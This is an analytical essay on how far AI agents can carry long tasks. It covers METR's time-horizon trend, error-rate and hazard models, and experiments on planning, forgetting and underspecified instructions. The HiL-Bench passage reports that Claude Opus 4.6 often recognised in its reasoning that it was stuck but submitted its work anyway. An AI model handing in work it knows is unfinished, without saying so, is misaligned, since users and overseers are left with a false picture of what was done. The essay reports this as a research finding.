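The most common criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. A program can check each result, whereas much paid work involves other people and has no agreed test of success. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor" and that agents do worse on messier ones, but argues that the trend still holds. Horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, though from very different starting points, and in the 2025 paper performance improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

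Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that extrapolations from METR's chart describe real work. Naam compares them with data OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. According to Faisal's summary, the horizon on that work at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart suggests.

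The comparison is weakened by the fact that METR did not measure these models' horizons at the points Naam uses. Naam estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap also doesn't contradict METR, which expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. But it is evidence against reading "a working week" as the horizon for office work in general. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original suite.

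Other critics question the human times used to measure task length. The new tasks are so long that timing several experts on each would be slow and expensive, and most of the human times in the November suite are estimates, according to Faisal. Even the measured times depend on which attempts METR counted. On the longer tasks in the 2025 study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and METR left out the failures when it calculated how long each task takes.

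ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much METR's time horizons depend on its estimates of human task times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This agrees with METR's view that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every task really took half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would halve, but the growth rate would stay the same.

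An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose the estimates are right for one-hour tasks but tasks rated at 40 hours really take 20. The newest models' horizons would then be twice as long as they should be while older models' would be correct, and the chart would show one doubling that never happened. METR may have caused such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. Kwa and colleagues may have seen a similar distortion in their 2025 paper when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models of about the same period. They suspect that the benchmark's human times, which assume an engineer who already knows the code, are too low, especially for the easier repairs.

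*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how long tasks take people without new human timings. It infers a task's difficulty from which models can solve it, then converts difficulty into human time using tasks whose human times are known. This would make it easier to add benchmarks, but the method seems less suited to very long tasks, because few of them have reliable human times to calibrate against.

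In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. They dropped that assumption and re-estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the agents than tasks that take about two. Outside that range, METR's assumption held fairly well. An agent whose time horizon rises from three minutes to 30 has therefore made much less progress than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

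The flat stretch may explain some of the rapid growth after 2023. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes and GPT-4o of about five or six, so their successors could double it several times fairly easily. The flat stretch can't explain growth from two hours to a week, because that range lies entirely outside it.

METR has addressed the shortage of long tasks by building more, in January and again in November. It answers the objection that exponential growth can't last by saying that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that a curve that eventually levels off looks just like an exponential early on. Fitting such a curve now would give very different ceilings after small changes in the data.

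### Is length itself the limit?

These results show no fixed length of work beyond which agents break down. The horizon grew from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about a working week for the best models of late 2026, nearly 700 times as long. In May 2025 Douglas and Patel were still discussing why agents could not do a full day's work. Within about a year, agents could do that much on tasks with clear instructions and automatic checks.

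The step-error explanation is consistent with this trend. If an agent has the same small chance of a fatal slip at every step, halving that chance doubles the number of steps it can take before its overall success drops to 50%. Steady improvement in reliability would therefore make the horizon grow exponentially. Task length would still be the limit at every stage, but agents could finish longer tasks. The trend can't distinguish this explanation from the alternative, that agents fail longer tasks because those tasks contain harder parts. The shape of each agent's curve is better evidence on that question.

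There is some evidence that agents also got better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed runs and found that 12 of GPT-4's 31 involved repeating an action that hadn't worked, compared with two of 32 for the later model o1. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the groups aren't strictly comparable. An agent that notices a mistake and tries something else can get through many more steps than its error rate would suggest. But the agents still seemed to struggle when they had no clear feedback loop or had to find information themselves. Douglas said much the same in May 2025.

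METR's suite removes most of those difficulties by design, because the instructions are complete and the task contains what the agent needs. Fast growth under these conditions fits Douglas's claim that agents go far when the problem is well scoped. It also makes length alone a poor explanation for failures on ordinary jobs that take a person 20 minutes. But the suite doesn't isolate the effects of scope or feedback. To do that, METR would have to give agents tidy and untidy versions of the same task and compare the results.

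The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. The contractors who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers were doing the same repairs, so they presumably spent most of the extra hours learning how the code fitted together. In the invoice repair, a developer who already knew that the sales report shared the date function might finish in ten minutes, while a newcomer could spend an hour or more finding that out. METR would record the newcomer's time, so the task lengths on its chart include some time spent learning the code.

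## Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks?

One reason may simply be that a longer task offers more chances to slip. If steps are independent, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the number of steps the agent can manage at that rate:

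n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right can complete a 69-step task half the time, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete a 693-step task half the time. For an 80% success rate, the task lengths fall to 22 and 223 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short questions understate progress, because a gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy can make the feasible task ten times as long.

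Both assumptions are questionable, because steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often undo a mistake, as it did in the invoice repair when a failing test showed that its first edit was wrong. But the formula makes specific predictions, so seeing where they fail is useful.

### A constant risk per minute

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gets around this by measuring length in minutes of human working time. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. If it is constant, each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive material, and the half-life is the agent's 50% time horizon, h. The chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is

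S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work, even if it works one day at a time, because it has to succeed on both days. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

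Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. The curve would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same rate, since halving the hazard rate doubles both. Ord saw the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

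### Does the risk stay constant?

The table compares the ratio of 0.32 with METR's estimates for four agents. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and those for GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform*. The other figures come from METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a LessWrong post, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the risk were constant | METR's 80% horizon |
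|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 min | 52 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

On shorter tasks, all four agents did worse than a constant risk predicts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon runs from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes the 44 minutes that a constant risk predicts. The four agents also attempted largely the same tasks, so any peculiarity of those tasks affects all four results.

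Part of the gap also comes from METR's method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. To demonstrate this, METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

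Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both corrections applied in full to Claude Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes, close to the 60 minutes that Ord's constant-risk model would then predict. The true corrections are probably smaller, but the ratio between the two horizons alone isn't enough to refute Ord's model.

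Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If a task listed at 20 minutes really takes an hour, an agent that fails it will appear to have failed an easy one.

Hamilton (2026) tested the idea more directly by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk to change during a task:

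S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

λ sets the overall level of risk and k sets how it changes. The risk is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every agent, and about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones. If k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, or 21 minutes for GPT-5, which is close to METR's figure of 25 minutes. An agent would complete about 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under a constant risk.

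This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-risk model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). Ord also notes that newer agents improved through a lower λ, with little change in k. They make fewer fatal mistakes at every stage, but the way the risk changes over a task has stayed much the same.

People had a k of about 0.37, so their success rate fell more slowly on very long tasks. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant risk would give them a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because people are better at correcting mistakes, or just because the figures combine the results of stronger and weaker people.

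The Weibull curve is not clearly right either, since it fitted seven of the models better than METR's logistic curve and seven worse. The choice makes little difference near a 50% success rate, but Ord calculates that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. For GPT-5, a constant risk would give a 99% horizon of two minutes, four times the half-minute from METR's curve. The data are least informative at these high success rates, which are the ones Bricken's "nines of reliability" concern.

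### Tasks that always fail

A falling risk may mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work, perhaps because one that gets through the early stages has understood the task. In the original essay, Ord raised another possible explanation, that the risk stays constant within each task but is higher on some tasks than on others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hourly risk, it would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour ones. Instead, it completes 41% and 33%, because nearly all its successes come from the easier half.

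These differences between tasks seem to be large, since GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. Random slips alone would not produce this pattern. If the risk of failure were constant and the half-life were 137 minutes, an agent given METR's six attempts at each task would succeed every time on only about 7% of 90-minute tasks and fail every time on only about 5% of three-hour tasks.

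Luck still affects GPT-5's results. If it succeeded half the time on the remaining third of tasks, where its results were mixed, luck would account for a third of the variation and differences between tasks for the other two-thirds.

We can't tell from the pattern why those tasks are different. They might need a fact GPT-5 lacks, contain one step it can't do, or have a faulty test. The "risk per step" model can fit this pattern if one step has almost no chance of success, but then the number of steps no longer explains much about why the agent fails.

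*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, explains the data about as well as Ord's model without dividing tasks into steps. In the Bradley–Terry model, which is related to chess ratings, a player with score a beats a player with score b with probability a / (a + b). If the agent's score is its horizon h and the task's score is its length t, the agent succeeds with probability h / (h + t). The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, exactly the ratio METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On this view, longer tasks are harder, and agents can fail at them more often without accumulating errors.

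METR's data can't show whether length or difficulty causes the failures because, as Hamilton points out, the longer tasks also tend to be harder. To separate the two, researchers have to lengthen a task without making any step harder.

### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues built such a task. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one or more words, looks up their values, and adds them to a running total. The model doesn't have to plan, because each turn supplies the words to look up, and the dictionary contains every fact it needs. Any failure must therefore come from carrying out the instructions, which Sinha and colleagues call execution.

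They first tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models got one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of being free of mistakes. For a model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

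The accuracy of individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not make later turns count as wrong. Hamilton's analysis found the opposite trend, with risk falling as a task went on. Both findings can be right, because METR's tasks vary in difficulty and agents can test their work, while the adding task repeats the same step and the model gets no sign that a total is wrong.

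The decline had two likely causes. Models may handle long inputs worse regardless of content, or their own earlier mistakes may lead to more. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no wrong answers in the record, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone lowered it. Accuracy fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest it occurs because training teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

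Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was free of errors. Their accuracy still dropped when the record contained mistakes, so larger size did not prevent self-conditioning.

Earlier mistakes did not make later ones more likely in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made these models aim for a correct result rather than a likely continuation. It may also have helped that the record omitted their earlier reasoning and that they didn't refer back to previous answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect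 of earlier mistakes. Telling models to recheck their totals didn't remove it either, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, none of the large models could reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, the longest lists that models could add correctly at least 80% of the time were:

| Model | Numbers added in one turn |
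|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

GPT-5's result corresponds to about one fatal mistake in 10,000 additions, by the formula at the start of this section. Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real agents must choose among many actions, and there may be several good plans.

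### Bad first moves

An agent can also carry out every step correctly and fail because it chose the wrong steps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this using questions about a knowledge graph, a network in which each link is a fact connecting two things. To answer a question, the model had to follow the right chain of links. Each question came with a part of the network guaranteed to contain a correct chain, so missing facts could not explain a failure.

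Researchers compared three ways of choosing a path using the same model, mostly Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B. The first takes whichever link looks best at each step. The second, beam search, keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by how good each step looks. The third, lookahead, simulates what would follow from each choice before choosing. As questions required longer paths, accuracy dropped quickly with the first two methods and much more slowly with lookahead.

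The main problem was the first step, where the first two methods often chose a link that looked promising but led to a poor part of the network. All three methods performed equally well when the researchers forced the model to start with a correct link, and all three failed when it had to start with one of the misleading links. This is good evidence that early choices caused the difference, because the researchers changed the choice directly instead of inferring its importance from failed runs.

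They also proved that choosing the best-looking step can do arbitrarily badly, and that keeping more partial paths doesn't remove the problem. In some environments, they proved, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best path. These are worst-case results about specially constructed environments, so they don't show how often ordinary tasks have this problem.

It is unclear how far the experiment applies to current agents. LLaMA 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and newer models may consider several steps ahead while they reason. Lookahead also requires a way to predict the results of an action, which a graph provides but a company's email system doesn't. But software agents can often reverse a bad choice. In the invoice repair, editing the shared date function was a tempting first move, but recovering from it took only one failed test and an undo.

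### Labelling 3,100 runs

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of failure in more realistic work. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks, with over 3,100 runs in total.

HORIZON started with short tasks that agents could do, then lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or by joining separate tasks. For example, one web task required the agent to find out what customers thought of a brush and how much the latest cancelled order and the latest pending order cost. METR would count this as three short tasks. HORIZON therefore partly measures how well agents keep track of several jobs at once.

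As tasks got longer, success rates usually held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came at a different length in each field, earliest on websites and with the robot arms. Chen and colleagues call it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks, and these differences suggest that no single step threshold would apply to every field.

In the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. If the second length had doubled the work and errors were independent, GPT-5-mini would still have succeeded about 86% of the time. However, the models had to write the whole plan before the robot moved, so they couldn't see when it dropped a block and have it pick the block up. The steep decline may be due as much to the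 lack of feedback as to task length.

The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the decline. For websites and operating systems, the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the short tasks would look easier than they are.

To find out why runs failed, Wang, Bai and colleagues had a language model read the records and assign seven types of failure:

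- **Environment:** something changes or breaks and the agent doesn't notice.
- **Instruction:** the request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it.
- **Planning:** the agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order.
- **Accumulated errors:** later steps build on an earlier mistake.
- **False assumption:** the agent relies on something it never checked.
- **Forgetting:** the agent ignores an earlier instruction or result that is still in the record.
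- **Memory limit:** the information no longer fits in the context window.

The first four types made up 72.5% of the failures and the last three 27.5%. The paper concludes that planning and memory problems become dominant as tasks get longer. But the last three types are forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions, so forgetting and memory limits together account for at most 27.5% of the failures.

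The labels are hard to verify. Two experts labelled 40 failed runs, and their agreement was 0.61 out of 1. The language model's agreement with one expert was 0.84, also on 40 runs. The higher score may mean that the model learned that expert's habits. Forty runs spread over seven types also leave few examples of each.

The types of failure also overlap. In one run, the agent added a detergent to a wish list, looked up a cancelled order, and then searched for a detergent again. This looks like forgetting, but a reader could also call it bad planning. Another agent cancelled an order as requested but reported this in a sentence when the task required the single word "Canceled". It failed the task, although a customer would probably have been satisfied.

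Sinha and colleagues had similar trouble identifying self-conditioning in realistic tasks. Using another team's notes on failed runs, they estimated that agents repeated or built on their own mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They concede that whether a step in such tasks was correct is often a matter of opinion. An agent may also repeat a search because it can't find a better approach, rather than because the record of its earlier attempts influenced it.

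### Execution, planning or forgetting?

Forgetting has the weakest support of the three as a general cause. HORIZON labels some failures as forgetting but doesn't test whether restoring the forgotten information would make the run succeed. In the adding task, the largest models had almost no trouble after 100 turns when the record of earlier turns contained no errors. Neither study tested jobs that fill the context window many times over, so forgetting could still cause failures there.

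The evidence on planning is better because Wang, Wu and colleagues changed the first move and saw the results change. But they did this mainly with one small model, in a setting where a wrong turn was hard to reverse. HORIZON's labels also point to planning, and they cover stronger models and more realistic tasks. Neither paper tested the leading models of late 2026.

Execution errors clearly cause failures in models that answer without reasoning, but they explain much less about why reasoning models fail. At GPT-5's error rate in the adding task, an agent would complete 30 steps without an error 99.7% of the time. The coding agents in Li and colleagues' experiment made about 30 file reads, edits and test runs per task, yet fixed only 23% of the bugs without help. Independent errors would explain that success rate only if about one action in 20 caused the whole task to fail.

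Such a rate is possible, since choosing an edit is much harder than adding a number. But if the slips were random, a clue about the bug should have done little to prevent them. Giving the agents a reproduction test, which specified precisely what the repair had to achieve, raised the success rate to 67% and eliminated more than half of the failures.

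## What happens when the task is not fully specified?

In the ORACLE-SWE experiment, agents gained most from a test that specified what the repair had to achieve. Ordinary requests rarely come with one. Suppose the shop in Auckland sends its agent another one-line message, "Make the export faster."

### What the request leaves open

The agent first needs to know the goal, including which export to speed up and what "faster" means. The shop may export orders, invoices and stock lists, and "faster" could mean that the file arrives sooner or that the page stops freezing while the customer waits. The agent also needs to know the constraints, such as whether the new file must match the old one exactly. It needs to know what it may change, since the quickest fix might be a new database index that slows down every sale. Finally, it needs to know when to stop. Cutting the export time from 40 seconds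 to 20 may be enough, or the shop may need it down to five seconds.

The agent can find out some of this itself, for example by timing the export to see which database query is slow. Only the user knows other details, such as the fixed column order that the accountant's software expects. Some choices are still open. The shop may never have considered whether hour-old figures would be acceptable in exchange for an instant download, so a direct question might get no useful answer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, argue that people are often vague because they have not yet formed their intentions and need to see some results first. They trained models to help users work out what they want, and in a study with 75 people the models made conversations more satisfying and efficient.

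Incomplete requests are common in the records of *SWE-chat* (2026), which collects coding sessions from open-source developers who agree to share them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions omitted something that later proved necessary. Annotators for *BASIS* (2026) judged the instructions incomplete, incorrect or both in 47 of 100 sessions. They looked only at sessions with more than eight turns, which probably contain more unclear requests than shorter ones do. According to Liu and colleagues, an agent could have inferred from the project 52% of the useful requirements that users added later, but the rest had to come from the user.

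### Taking details away and letting the agent ask

Researchers measure how missing details affect agents' performance by removing part of a complete task's instructions and running agents on both versions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) did this with the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing many of the code snippets and error messages. Agents got the full report, the short version alone, or the short version plus a simulated user who could use the full report to answer their questions.

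Every model did better when it could ask questions, by up to 74% compared with the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, which works out to about 62% of problems solved instead of 69%. Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its full-report rate. These percentages include problems a model could already solve from the short version, so an agent that solved half its usual number without asking would start at 50%.

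The prompt in this condition required the models to ask questions. Without that instruction, they went ahead on most reports and asked nothing. Even when encouraged to ask, most models had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this well, with accuracies of 89% and 84%.

The shortened reports also lack technical details that naturally vague reports often include, so the experiment may overstate how much vagueness hurts performance. Vijayvargiya and colleagues define an underspecified report as one that lacks something an expert would need, so a human developer with only the short version would often fail too, but would probably ask for the missing information.

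In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide whether to ask for clarification. They took 150 software tasks and 150 database queries and planted three to five gaps in each, such as a missing value, an ambiguous term or two conflicting requirements. The agent could use a tool to question a simulated human, who answered only questions about one of the gaps. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and what share of the gaps it asked about.

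| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |

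The drop is so large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent noticed each of four gaps 80% of the time, independently, it would resolve all four in only 41% of attempts. The share of gaps the agent asked about is therefore a better measure of its judgement than the pass rate. On software tasks, every model asked about fewer than 40% of the gaps.

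The models also asked many useless questions. About three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on software tasks had nothing to do with a gap. Reminding agents to ask at the start would not have been enough, because many gaps appeared only during the work. On database requests, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it could read just the request. In 45% of what the paper classes as alignment failures, Opus 4.6 recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

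Newer models did much better in a test where they were told to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client for as long as it liked, but then had to build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%.

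Two smaller models also attempted the tasks without asking questions and with the complete requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% without questions, 49% with questions and 75% with complete requirements. Asking therefore recovered 43 of the 69 percentage points it lost when requirements were missing, or 62%. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71% in the same conditions, so asking recovered 52% of its loss. This is strong evidence that missing requirements limited both agents, because only the available information changed. But both still failed at least a quarter of the tasks with complete requirements.

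The agents that asked questions did not always understand the answers. In a separate run afterwards, each model had to explain what the client wanted. Each got between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements wrong even though the client had fully disclosed them.

### When an answer comes too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps an agent at different points in a task. They prevented the agent from asking questions and gave it the missing fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally needed.

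The timing of clarification mattered most when the goal was missing. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 40% of tasks when they never received the goal and 80% when they had it from the start. They succeeded on 78% when the goal came after 10% of the work and 50% when it came after 30%. After 70%, it no longer helped. Supplying a missing input, such as which data source to use, helped until slightly later in the work. Success was 33% without the input, 46% when it came early, and 25% when it came after 90% of the work. By then, the interruption may have done more harm than good.

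The paper concludes that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but its results for constraints contradict this. On SWE-bench Pro, agents succeeded on 56% of tasks when they never learned a missing constraint and on 68% when they learned it at the 90% mark. An agent that learns a constraint late may only need to correct its work, while learning the goal late can make all the earlier work useless. Some of these groups contained very few tasks, so the percentages are uncertain.

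When agents could choose whether to ask questions, they rarely asked early enough. In 100 sessions per model on underspecified office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through, and Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

### Instructions spread over several turns

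A user may also supply every detail, but spread over several messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested the effect of this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One was a math problem about a boy who makes snowballs while some of them melt. In the split version, the first message asks only how long he needs to get ready, and later messages give his speed, his target and the rate of melting. Fifteen models attempted six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents, with ten runs per instruction.

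Models' scores fell by an average of 39% when they received the task in pieces, one per turn. They kept 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces as a list in one message, so the wording does not explain the drop. Models that reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, lost about as much as the others.

Most of the performance loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi define a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by only 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale.

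The conversations suggest that this happened because models tended to propose a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and keep those guesses after the user supplied the real details. In another test, the simulated user repeated all the requirements at the end. GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%, but it scored 91% when it received the same list without the earlier conversation. The conversation therefore lowered its score by 14 percentage points, even though the model had all the requirements by the end. This resembles the adding task, where a record full of mistakes led to further mistakes.

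These results come from chat models released in 2025 or earlier, mostly working without tools, and the effect may not be permanent. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested questions answered from retrieved documents, unreliability increased for all ten models, but by only 5 to 8 points. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training raised a small Llama model's score on split instructions from 45% to 72%.

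For coding agents, the closest equivalent is *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026). It takes 75 fully specified tasks from three benchmarks and gives the instructions to a simulated user, modelled on the terse, demanding developers common in the SWE-chat records. The user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and adds requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when given complete instructions and 26.7% with this user, while GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. The average cost of a GPT-5.5 run rose from $2.78 to $9.84. With a user who explained the requirements when asked, both models still solved only 29%.

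The agents usually received the information in the end, with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 addressing over 90% of the goals on average. A language model labelled the causes of 287 failed runs, and ordinary bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. About 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is a fault in the test. The labels are uncertain, but they suggest that piecemeal instructions cause trouble with memory and revision as well as scoping.

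### METR's messiness score

All these experiments deliberately withhold or delay information. In their 2025 study of time horizons, Kwa and colleagues instead measured how messy their existing tasks were. They listed 16 properties that make real work messier than a benchmark, such as a novel situation, a limited resource and the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each task got one point for every property it had.

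They then compared each task's success rate with the rate its length predicted. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If two tasks take a person equally long but one scores 2 and the other 6, agents' success rate should be about 32 percentage points lower on the messier one. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success rates that length did not explain.

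Among tasks that take people under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the less messy and the messier halves. However, the average task scored 3.2 for messiness and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The 8-point penalty and the steady progress may not extend to work that messy.

The score also covers much more than unclear instructions. A fully specified task can be messy because its environment keeps changing or because one mistake ruins it. METR had a person complete each task from its instructions before using it, so serious omissions should be rare in the suite. The 8 points are therefore not an estimate of how much vague requests hurt performance.

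### The assistant and the senior engineer

In the blog post *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, software engineer Edward Yang argues that agents scope work badly because they act as helpful assistants, whose first duty is to follow the user's instructions. A senior engineer works out what a project needs, including things nobody has requested.

Yang's example is a request for a command-line calculator. Adding automated tests, crash reports and usage tracking would be ridiculous if the user wants a small script, but leaving out the tests would be negligent if the user plans to release the calculator to the public. The request is the same in both cases, so only the circumstances show which response is right. A senior engineer hired to lead a large project would spend the first weeks reading code, talking to people and doing small starter tasks, but most users would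 be startled if a coding agent began by asking about partner teams and the company's priorities.

Benchmarks may reinforce the assistant's role. Trinh and colleagues point out that most give full credit for a lucky guess and none for a good question. In Snorkel AI's July 2026 press release, project lead Henry Kiss Ehrenberg similarly complains that most benchmarks treat agents "like junior engineers" by giving them overly specific requirements.

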